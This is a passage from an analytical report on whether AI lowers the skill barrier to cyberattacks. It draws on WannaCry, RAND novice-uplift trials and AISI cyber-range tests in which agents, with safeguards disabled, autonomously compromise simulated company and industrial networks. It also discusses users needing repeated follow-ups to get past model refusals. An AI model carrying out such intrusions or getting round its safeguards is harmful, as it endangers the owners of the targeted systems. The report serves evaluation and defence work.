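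Criminals have divided up the work further. Some ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, rent their software to affiliates who carry out the attacks. An affiliate doesn't need to know how to write the software or run the payment system. Other groups, such as Conti, have kept staff on a payroll and had a personnel department.

Governments can buy skill as well. In *Countering cyber proliferation*, DeSombre, Shires and colleagues (2021) studied firms that sell access to phones, accounts and computers, mostly to states that could not develop the means themselves. Researchers had traced the use of 72 previously unknown flaws to particular attackers, and 14 of these led back to private companies, more than to any single state. DeSombre and colleagues conclude that states can get and use cyber capabilities more easily than nuclear ones. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*,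 a report for the Atlantic Council, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) found that governments increasingly prefer complete chains of exploits to separate pieces. Buyers can almost never be sure that nobody else has the same exploits, partly because different researchers increasingly find the same flaws. This overlap suggests that more than a few people have the necessary skill.

But the trade in access does not show that tacit knowledge has stopped mattering. These firms also sell training and support, and the Emirati firm DarkMatter grew out of a project that recruited former American intelligence operatives. The buyers were getting tacit knowledge from people, as the laser laboratories did when they exchanged staff. Unlike a laboratory machine, an exploit may suddenly stop working when a manufacturer repairs a flaw and its customers install the repair, so a serious attacker needs people who can keep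 replacing it. Smeets heard one commander say that his main problem was "people, people, people".

### WannaCry: a borrowed exploit in clumsy hands

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much an attacker can do with somebody else's exploit. In April of that year a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the NSA is thought to have built, including an exploit known as EternalBlue. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

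The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other trusts in England's National Health Service, and 34 of those were locked out of devices. Officials estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Poor defences made the disruption possible. Every infected organisation was running Windows systems that were out of date or lacked an available patch, although the health service's computing agency had issued warnings in March and April. None of the 88 trusts the agency inspected before the attack had passed.

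WannaCry failed to make much money, though. KPBS's *From Kill Switch To Bitcoin, 'WannaCry' Showing Signs Of Amateur Flaws* (2017) reported that the attackers used only three payment addresses for all their victims and apparently had to send out each unlocking code by hand. Fewer than 200 victims had paid by then. The program also contained a kill switch, an unregistered web address that it tried to contact. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the address for less than $11, which stopped the program from spreading. *Why a Global Cyber Crisis Stalled-This Time* (Hackett, 2017) quotes a security strategist who described the attack as a Ferrari engine in the body of a Ford Focus, and reports that the attackers had collected about $80,000 by 18 May.

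The World Economic Forum's *WannaCry caused panic, but didn't make much money. Why?* (2017) compares WannaCry with CryptoWall, an earlier ransomware program that brought in $325 million from about 406,000 attempted infections. CryptoWall made roughly $800 per attempt, while WannaCry made 40 cents for each computer it affected. The comparison is rough because the WannaCry figure covers less than a week and the kill switch left many infected computers unlocked, but these factors can't explain all of a roughly 2,000-fold gap.

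Smeets, despite his doubts about exploits, agrees that WannaCry would probably have spread much less without the leak. The attackers' mistakes over payment are weaker evidence that they lacked tacit knowledge, because someone could have corrected those mistakes in a sentence or two, and better criminal software already handled payments automatically. At most they lacked relational knowledge, and part of that was for sale. Early evidence pointed only weakly to North Korea, but Smeets now attributes the attack to North Korean state hackers. If he is right, the attackers were not beginners and could put a leaked exploit to work, but still did not know how to run an extortion business, which suggests that skill in one part of an attack does not bring skill in the others.

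Jonathan Knudsen, a researcher quoted in ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*, thinks WannaCry "wasted" a frightening exploit and could have been much worse with better design. Later in 2017 Sandworm released NotPetya, a worse attack that also used the leaked American tools. It spread from a Ukrainian accounting software firm around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. Sandworm had more practice, but it also had an easier job. NotPetya was only disguised as ransomware and had no means of restoring files, so nobody had to collect payments or answer victims. The program also hit Russian organisations, so apparently even Sandworm couldn't confine the damage to its intended targets, or didn't care to.

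### Six kinds of know-how

These cases suggest that "skill in cyber attack" covers at least six different things. None of the scholars above divides it this way or applies Collins's categories to it, so the classification below is this report's inference from their evidence.

An attacker may need to find and exploit flaws, move through a network to the computer that matters, avoid detection, and understand the target's processes, such as how a plant runs its centrifuges or how a company approves payments. The attacker then has to turn access into money or damage. If the job is too big for one person, somebody must also recruit people, divide the work among them, and keep them from cheating or talking.

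An AI system can learn these things from text and from practice. The text includes remarks that no manual contains, so the system may pick up a good deal of relational knowledge. If one builder in a thousand has mentioned the awkward capacitor, a system trained on all their messages may have learned about it. Practice helps most when the system can easily make many attempts and a computer can judge each one. Neither text nor practice supplies knowledge that its holders keep secret or that concerns a single workplace.

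| Kind of know-how | Collins's kinds | What text and practice offer | When an AI should learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Mostly explicit or relational | Much published work; a computer can check each attempt | First |
| Moving through a network | Mostly relational | Much written on common systems; practice on cyber ranges | Soon after |
| Avoiding detection | Relational, often secret; partly collective | Less in writing; realistic practice needs active defenders | Later |
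| Understanding the target's processes | Relational and local; partly collective | General engineering and business knowledge, but few local details | General part early, local part only at the target |
| Turning access into money or damage | Relational for damage; relational and collective for money | Easy to practise crude damage on a test system; hard to practise extortion | Crude damage early, money late |
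| Running an organisation | Largely collective | Many descriptions, few measurable trials | Last |

AI agents will probably learn to find flaws before they learn other attack skills, because finding flaws is the easiest to learn from written examples and trial and error. Researchers publish flaws along with their repairs, programs are text, and a test system shows whether an exploit works. Experts have hunches about where to look, but an AI that can make thousands of attempts relies less on good hunches. Moving through a network can be learned in a similar way, but success takes many steps and an early mistake may not show until much later. Agents can practise on a cyber range, though only on the kinds of network its builders thought of.

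Avoiding detection is harder to learn because the attacker often never finds out what gave him away. It also depends on what the defenders regard as normal. A login at three in the morning may be routine in one company and alarming in another. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that AI automation benefits defence more than attack because attack requires creative deception. Smeets compares hackers to magicians and says that the one who invents a trick is better than the one who copies it. But he adds that good agencies use the simplest trick that will fool a given audience, and WannaCry needed no new trick to infect unpatched computers. The need for creativity is therefore a barrier mainly when defenders already know the old tricks.

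Some of what an attacker needs to know about a target is general, and textbooks explain how a centrifuge or a payroll works. The rest is specific to the site, and the need for this local knowledge is what made Stuxnet so expensive. Training on public text would not give an AI the settings that one plant's engineers had never written down. In an ordinary office the obstacle may be lower, because staff explain much of their work to one another in documents and messages, and an intruder who can read those quickly can learn on the spot. Smeets has a similar worry about criminals, who used to steal more files than they could read, often in languages they did not know. He thinks AI now lets them find out what they have and put more pressure on victims, though he admits that hard evidence is lacking.

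Once an attacker has access, he needs little more know-how to cause crude damage, as Shamoon and NotPetya both suggest, but precise damage requires knowledge of the target's processes. Extortion also requires judging people, such as how much a victim will pay and whether he believes the threat. An attacker can buy software for part of this, but he gets few chances to learn the rest and may wait weeks for the result of each attempt.

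Collins would expect collective knowledge to remain a barrier longest. That prediction is less safe now, because his main example was the rules of a language, and AI models have since learned to write fluently from text alone. Knowing how to run a criminal organisation will probably still be the last kind that AI learns, since few groups record honestly why they broke up and nobody can rerun the failure to find out. It may also be the knowledge an attacker can most easily do without. A group like Conti needed a personnel department because it had employees, but a person who hands most of the work to software has far fewer people to recruit, pay or trust.

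## Did AI chatbots enable novices to carry out attacks?

An AI may know a lot about attacking computers and still be of little use to a beginner who has to carry out its advice. The most direct test of whether chatbots enable novices to carry out attacks is a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned from the research organisation RAND. In the trial, the chatbots of 2025 mostly did not. They probably gave novices some help, but the trial was too small to measure how much, and almost nobody managed the harder attacks.

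### The RAND trial

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. The researchers sorted them into novices and technical participants, and gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

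Participants attempted three complete attack chains of differing difficulty, covering network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They answered questions along the way, so the researchers could measure how far they got and how long they took, as well as whether they finished. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, adds that participants had eight hours and used the AI only as a chatbot. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, so that group was somewhat stronger than "technical user" usually implies.

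On the easiest chain, AI raised the proportion of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, and the proportion of technical participants by 5. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains, with or without AI. AI's estimated effects on finishing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. Aguirre and colleagues describe the larger gain for novices as limited evidence that AI narrows differences in skill. AI also gave the largest advantage to lower-ranked teams in a hacking contest reported in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*.

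Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret because, although the trial assigned people to AI at random, they compare only those who finished, and AI may have affected who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have failed, they probably took longer than the others and lowered the AI group's average speed. The 2.2 figure would then understate how much AI sped up the stronger novices. But with few finishers, a handful of unusually quick or slow people could also have produced much of the difference.

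### What an insignificant result means here

An insignificant result means that chance alone could plausibly have produced a difference of the size observed, not that the true difference is zero. *How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter on testing interventions, explains that a study with too few people can easily make a treatment that works look ineffective (a type II error).

The RAND trial had 157 people, but dividing them by skill and access to AI leaves only about 40 in each group if the skill tiers were equal in size. Groups this small give an imprecise estimate of how much AI helped novices. In a hypothetical example, if 16 of 40 novices with AI finished the easiest chain and 9 of 40 did so without it, the difference would be 17.5 percentage points, close to what RAND found. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −2 to about 37 points, which is consistent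 both with AI giving no help and with AI more than doubling the number of successful novices.

If the real gain were 17.5 points, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about four times in ten. Raising that to eight times in ten would require roughly 110 novices in each group. The apparent gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it is the difference between two estimated effects and carries the error of both.

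When almost everyone in both groups fails a harder chain, completion rates can't show whether people with AI learned more or came closer to succeeding. They do show that few people could finish. If, say, 2 of 78 people with AI had completed a hard chain, the true success rate would probably be below 9 per cent. So the trial is fairly good evidence against a large effect on difficult attacks when people use 2025 chatbots for a day, but poor evidence against a moderate effect on easy ones.

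### Help with starting and help with executing

AI helped novices most on the first questions in the chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would have improved people's chances at every stage.

Help with starting can raise the number of people who finish even if it does nothing for the later stages. For example, if 40 of 100 novices get past the first questions without AI and half of those finish, 20 finish in total. If 76 get past the first questions with AI and half of those finish, the total is 38, a gain of 18 points that all comes from the start. But the extra 36 people are presumably weaker than the 40 who would have got through on their own, so a smaller share of them would probably finish without further help. If they do just as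 well, AI must be helping them later on too, so a gain concentrated at the beginning doesn't rule out some help with execution.

Even so, the pattern makes sense in terms of tacit knowledge. Beginners starting a challenge need to know what kind of problem it is, what the usual tools are called and what to look at first. Much of this is written down, and an experienced friend could quickly explain the rest. Later, they have to decide whether an odd result matters and when to give up on an idea. Advice helps less with these decisions because beginners have to apply it themselves, and the adviser knows the situation only from their description.

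*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest and analysed 2,299 messages from their conversations with an AI assistant. All the participants had AI, so the study cannot measure uplift, but it shows in much more detail how people used the AI's advice.

Most participants said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command before running it, but during the contest they typically ran commands straight away and sent back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds. They almost never rejected a suggested command. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought the participants were little more than an interface between the AI and the computer. On harder challenges, those who knew little about security tended to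 leave out information the AI needed and then spent a long time on an idea that could not work. Stronger players told the AI what they had noticed and what they suspected, which steered it towards a better approach.

One participant with no experience in any of the contest's subjects did better by treating the AI as a teacher. They kept asking for information, used it in the next task, and came second among the complete beginners. Their main difficulty was not knowing which questions to ask. This casts doubt on the idea that a chatbot can simply supply relational tacit knowledge, because the chatbots in these studies mostly had only the information that users chose to give them. A builder of the TEA laser would not have thought to ask about the capacitor lead, but a good teacher would have noticed it on looking at the apparatus.

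Tang and colleagues also ran agents on the same challenges with the same models, and the best agents outscored most of the human teams. The models could evidently do more than many participants got out of them, so the participants' failures don't show that the models lacked the missing skill.

### One student in Klagenfurt

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a case study from the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, also found that AI helped most with getting started. An undergraduate with no hacking experience attempted capture-the-flag challenges over almost a year. She had more than a chatbot, because she used Cybersecurity AI, an agent framework that connects a language model to security tools. She then tried five challenges from a national competition, and the researchers compared her results with a survey of 29 people who had attempted them the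 year before.

She solved four of the five challenges. She was quicker than the survey average on two of those, including the one rated hard, which took her 4 hours against an average of 7.7. But a beginner's challenge took her 7 hours against an average of 1.8, partly because the framework could not operate one of its tools properly and she had to do some of the work by hand. She gave up on the fifth challenge after ten hours and twenty attempts. She generally tried more approaches than the others and spent less time on each.

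She recalled that before the study she had not known "how and where to start". The AI gave her an overview of the possible approaches and broke the work into steps. By the end, she said she could do beginner-level tasks on her own, though she might still need help with advanced ones. If so, she had learned some of the skill and no longer depended on the AI for it, which matters for the tacit knowledge argument.

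These results are weak evidence about novices in general. The student had about six years of experience in operating and engineering computer systems, so by most standards she was a technical user. She was also one of the study's two authors, and the account of what she learned comes from her own logs and recollections. Nobody knows how she would have done without AI after a year of practice. The survey is also a weak comparison, because people reported their own times, only four gave usable answers on the hard challenge, and most of the 29 had some experience of using AI in their work. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge that her quick progress may have come from skills she already had. One case can show that a person with her background can get this far with AI, but not how often that would happen or how much of it was due to AI.

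### Other reasons for the small effect

Chatbots may have helped so little in the RAND trial because participants lacked skill, but the models' safeguards were also an obstacle. Half of the participants with AI had at least one query refused, and 40 per cent of those, or about one AI user in five, needed three or more follow-ups. This wasted time, and participants had only eight hours.

Refusals probably do not explain most of the failures, though. Half of the AI users met none, and nearly everyone still failed the harder chains. Some of them may have avoided refusals only because they never got far enough to ask for anything sensitive. In their biology trial, Hong and colleagues removed the filters on dangerous biological questions and still found no significant gain in completing the core tasks. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 91 per cent of the errors caused by safeguards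 occurred in the conversations of people with little experience of using AI on security problems. This suggests that refusals hinder beginners more than others, and that the RAND figures might underestimate what novices could do with a model that never refused.

Motivation could have affected the result in either direction. A volunteer may give up on a frustrating puzzle that a thief would keep working on, so the trial may have underestimated what determined people can do. But Aguirre and colleagues think part of the early uplift came from AI encouraging people to continue. That effect doesn't involve passing on knowledge, and it should be smaller among people who are already determined. It may still matter to defenders, and the RAND team advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

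The time limit is a more serious problem when using the trial to judge the tacit knowledge claim. In its weak form, the claim is that missing skill causes delay. The trial can't distinguish a delay from a barrier, because a novice who would have finished in twenty hours and one who would never have finished both count as failures after eight. The student in Klagenfurt took seven hours over a single beginner's challenge, which suggests that eight hours is not long for a whole attack chain.

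Criminals have both time and motive, so their experience is a partial check on these two explanations. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Thomas, 2026) reports that low-skilled people on underground cybercrime forums got little use out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and that those who did benefit were largely already skilled. The researchers searched more than 100 million posts for discussions of AI from November 2022 onwards, and also found that the safeguards on major chatbots were having a significant effect, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Forum posts are an imperfect record, because people who succeed may keep quiet about it. But the study makes it harder to argue that chatbots would have helped novices much more if RAND had recruited more motivated participants and given them more time. It also suggests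 that a beginner who can already download a working script has less to gain from an AI that helps him write one, which a trial can miss.

The remaining explanation is the quality of the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the biology trial and found that bad advice had been easy to mistake for missing laboratory skill. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before doing any handwork. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the handwork looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. The AI models had often given wrong advice about this choice, which required no manual skill.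 Newer models no longer made several of the same mistakes and handled badly worded questions much better.

Nobody has published a similar reanalysis of the RAND trial, but its models are about the same age, and badly worded questions caused much of the trouble in the contest. AI has since improved quickly at cyber tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time human experts need, had been doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At that rate, task length would grow about tenfold between August 2025 and December 2026. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built.

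These results are for models working largely by themselves, and a better model does not automatically make its user better. RAND has since retested its challenges with newer models, which solved all of them, but it ran the models as agents. Because the retest changed both the model and who did the work, it doesn't measure how much a novice would gain from a 2026 model used only as a chatbot.

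## What changes when AI agents carry out the attack themselves?

In RAND's second test, published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from the human trial to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, both publicly available at the time. The models worked through Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer and read the results. They solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in usage fees.

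Sperisen and colleagues wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cyber attack. Beyond that, a person only had to set up the program and step in occasionally when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges, and point out that a chatbot can help with the installation.

That conclusion is probably right, but it is an inference from how little the operators did. The test had no novices and no control group, so it doesn't measure uplift. The operators were researchers who had already run a trial on the same challenges. They knew what a solution looked like and could recognise a hung process, whereas a beginner might leave it all night or interrupt one that was working normally. The times and costs are also a little low, because one model used progress that a different model had left on the target.

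A proper trial could be small. If nine in ten novices finished a hard challenge with an agent and none finished without AI, ten people in each group would almost certainly be enough to show the difference. The trial would also show how often novices get stuck on the parts that the RAND researchers found trivial.

### Passing on a skill and replacing it

A chatbot can help with an attack only by passing some of the skill to a person. The person looks at the screen, decides what to mention, reads the reply, carries it out and judges the result. Information can get lost at each step, as it did in the contest that Tang and colleagues studied. An agent runs each command itself and reads the whole output, including error messages that a beginner would have thought unimportant, then uses it to choose the next command.

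In Collins's laser study, a chatbot would have been like a telephone call to somebody who had never seen the apparatus, while an agent would have been like someone working at the bench. The agent might lack the information that the capacitor lead has to be short, but if it could move the capacitor twenty times in an hour, it would soon find this out. Trying something again on a computer usually takes little time or effort, so an agent can discover a good deal of relational knowledge that no text contained and no person told it. It does this by keeping a record of what it has tried and taking that record into account, without any change to the model's parameters.

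This is why Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that a beginner cannot tell when an AI's advice is wrong applies less well to agents. The beginner doesn't need to spot a wrong step if it produces a visible failure that the agent can correct. The objection still partly applies when the beginner has to judge whether the attack worked. In a CTF, finding a hidden string proves that the player has succeeded. A thief who asks an agent for a shop's customer records has to decide for himself whether the file he gets is the real one, which takes some judgement, though much less than stealing the records himself would.

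An agent that replaces a skill has different effects from an AI that teaches it. The student in Klagenfurt learned enough to do beginner's tasks alone, and she could still do them if she lost her AI. Someone who relies on an agent learns very little and would lose his ability if the developer closed his account, but he doesn't need a year of practice before he starts. Agents could also increase the number of attacks even if the number of attackers stayed the same, because a skilled person can attend to only a few targets at a time, while anyone who can pay for one agent can pay a little more to run two.

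Using agents to carry out attacks may also remove some of the warning that attackers used to give while they slowly learned their skills. People who learn from others leave traces when they join a forum, hire a teacher or recruit someone who has done the work before. Someone who uses an agent doesn't need to learn this way, so an intelligence agency has no such traces to notice, although the company that runs the model may have a record of everything they asked for.

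Unskilled attackers have long had the easy option of using somebody else's program. Sperisen and colleagues compare the agent's user with a "script kiddie", an attacker who could not exploit even a known flaw without code prepared by a better programmer. Claude Code writes such code on request and runs it. They think it reasonable to assume that novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. On the underground forums, low-skilled people had preferred ready-made scripts to AI coding tools, presumably because a script was less work, but an agent removes most of that advantage.

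### Is an agent a black box?

Like black-boxing, an agent gives users the result of a skill they don't have. But a polymerase chain reaction machine carries out only a single step, and its owner has to call an engineer when it breaks. An agent can do more for an attacker, because it can fit many steps together, work out why they fail, and repair or replace a tool that doesn't work.

Software exploits such as EternalBlue were black boxes with a short useful life, because they didn't work against a computer with the right patch. An agent that finds a flaw has been patched can look for another. It may not find one, but the user no longer depends on a single exploit.

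Agents are less dependable than most black boxes, though. A good laboratory machine does the same thing every time, whereas the same model with the same instructions may finish an attack on one run and fail on the next. The user can start again if runs are cheap and nobody is watching, but unreliability matters much more if a failed run alerts the victim, and an unskilled user can do little to rescue the attempt.

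Whether the model itself has tacit knowledge depends on the definition. Polanyi's point was that people know more than they can tell. A model's competence fits this fairly well, because nobody wrote it down as rules and nobody can turn the parameters into a manual that would make a novice an expert. MacKenzie and Spinardi, however, defined tacit knowledge by how people pass it on. By that definition a model's competence is explicit, because its parameters are a file that people can copy.

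When people have a skill they cannot put into words, it is nearly always hard to copy as well. A spy could not photograph the American bomb designers' judgement, so stolen documents were of limited use to the Soviet team. The argument about the spread of weapons depended on this difficulty of copying. A model's skill can be copied even if nobody can put it into words, because anyone who stole the model would get its judgement too. Nobody has to steal an open-weight model, and AISI has found that the best ones it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trail the leading closed models in cyber ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released in most of 2025.

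Collins would object to calling any of this knowledge, since a machine doesn't share human social life. His objection implies that machines should do worse where success depends on what people regard as normal. Attacking a computer often doesn't depend on that, because a server accepts or refuses a command regardless of what anyone thinks. Tests in which nobody is watching the network therefore can't refute Collins, since they leave out most of the work he would expect to be hard for a machine.

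### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

RAND's challenges were short enough for the agents to finish in an hour. A long attack is harder because the agent also has to keep track of what it has done and recover from its own mistakes. This still seemed a serious obstacle in early 2026. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes that year's International AI Safety Report, which concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help. Agents had run irrelevant commands, lost track of their situation and failed to recover from simple errors.

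AISI built cyber ranges to test this ability. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected users, became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

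Opus 4.6, one of the two models RAND used, solved challenges that nearly everyone in the human trial had failed, yet on average it got only halfway through The Last Ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different set-ups, but it is a reason not to treat RAND's harder challenges as equivalent to taking over a company's network.

The step counts also favour the weak form of the tacit knowledge claim over the strong form. The average number of steps completed rose much less abruptly than the number of finished attacks. If one looks only at finished attacks, the barrier seems to have broken suddenly in April, as the strong form predicts. But when every step has to succeed, a small improvement at each one greatly raises the chance of finishing. Suppose that the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, and that the agent had one try at each. It would finish 3 times in 10 with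 a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step, and 6 times in 10 with a 98.4 per cent chance. Real agents can retry and some steps are harder than others, but the example shows how gradual progress can look like a sudden break in the barrier.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports 3 successes in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* does describe the later version as much stronger, and attributes some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview to people unknowingly testing different versions.

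Better evidence of improvement comes from Cooling Tower, a second range that includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never completed the range, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so.

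Cooling Tower resembles Stuxnet's target more than an office network does. But a simulated plant contains only what its builders included, so it probably leaves out the local knowledge that made Stuxnet so expensive.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a real network in other ways. The models started with access to the network, the ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. However, AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and it expected Mythos Preview would have done better with more.

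### Measuring ability in human hours

Success counts on different ranges are hard to compare, so AISI also estimates a *cyber time horizon*. This is the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would take, that a model can complete with a given reliability, mostly set at 80 per cent. AISI's researchers give a model many separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a small test system, and use its successes and failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 80 per cent. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

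In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate of the doubling time had been 8 months. In a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to about an hour and a half at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either rate predicted. On the six tasks that AISI estimated would take an expert eight hours or more, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. The longest task was only 12 hours, so this set could not be used to measure how much longer the models' horizons were. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and without the cap the success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI's latest estimate of the doubling time,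 4.7 months, is therefore probably too long for the models that came afterwards. AISI could not say whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

The estimate has other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and few people had attempted the longest tasks. It also based the trend on few models, although leaving out any one of them kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months. Other researchers get broadly similar answers. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time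 of 5.7 months since 2024.

How long a task takes people is also a poor measure of the skill it requires. An expert may need ten minutes for something a novice could not do in a month, and another task may take all day only because it is tedious. Even a model with a short time horizon could therefore do things its user can't. AISI warns that AI fails at some tasks that people do quickly and succeeds at others that people find hard.

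### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company that does commercially sensitive research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a route for the attacker to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy and tried to secure the network much as a careful company would.

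On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced a result that surprised the people who had built the range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and a fault in the computing equipment cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time.

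| Range | What the model faced | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended network with a planted route | Mythos Preview, early version: 3 of 10; newer version: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Network that includes industrial control systems | Mythos Preview, early version: none; newer version: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Better secured network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

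GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true success rate on this range is above about 73 per cent. Constantin gives its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was the time of its fastest run, which cost about $50. Some newspapers compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed to break in.

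The missing route matters for tacit knowledge because a designer who plants a route will probably use a weakness that other people have described, and a model that has read enough may recognise it. In Zero Energy, the models had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. AISI observed them forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. They had no internet access, so they could not look up a method or download a better tool during the attack. Their behaviour looks a good deal like the judgement that bomb designers said they could not write down, although an experiment on a computer network gives a clear result far more quickly than a nuclear test does.

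AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect how the models behave with safeguards on, as they are for the public. With safeguards on, the models would probably refuse a request for the same attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, on OpenAI's own set of attempts to get round its protections, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The range results are therefore evidence of what the models can do, but only indirect evidence of what a novice could get them to do.

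A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but Thesis9 reports that AISI regards them as having started like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore weaker evidence about breaking in from outside, but still fairly strong evidence about what models can do once inside. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version.

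Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no active defenders trying to find and remove the models. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. A larger network would give an attacker more to search but also more places to get in, so the small size could have made the test easier or harder. AISI calls the results a floor, which is reasonable for the models' technical ability, but the results don't show that the models would do as well against a company with an active security team.

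GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. It was already good at shorter tasks. In tests that the security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent on simulated network attacks and 85 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on both. These are different tests from AISI's, but the results are consistent with mistakes compounding over a long attack, so that a model that makes a few more at each stage may hardly ever reach the end.

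Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It also measured evasion, where the newer model scored 52 per cent and the older one 51. Evasion is harder to practise than the other skills, so this result is roughly what one would expect. But the comparison covers only two models from one company, and the next model could easily score differently.

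## Who gains more from AI, novices or experts?

Experts can use agents too, and an expert who can now break into fifty small companies may be more of a worry than a beginner who can now break into one. Studies seem to disagree about whether beginners or experts gain more from AI, but they often measure different things.

### Three ways to measure a gain

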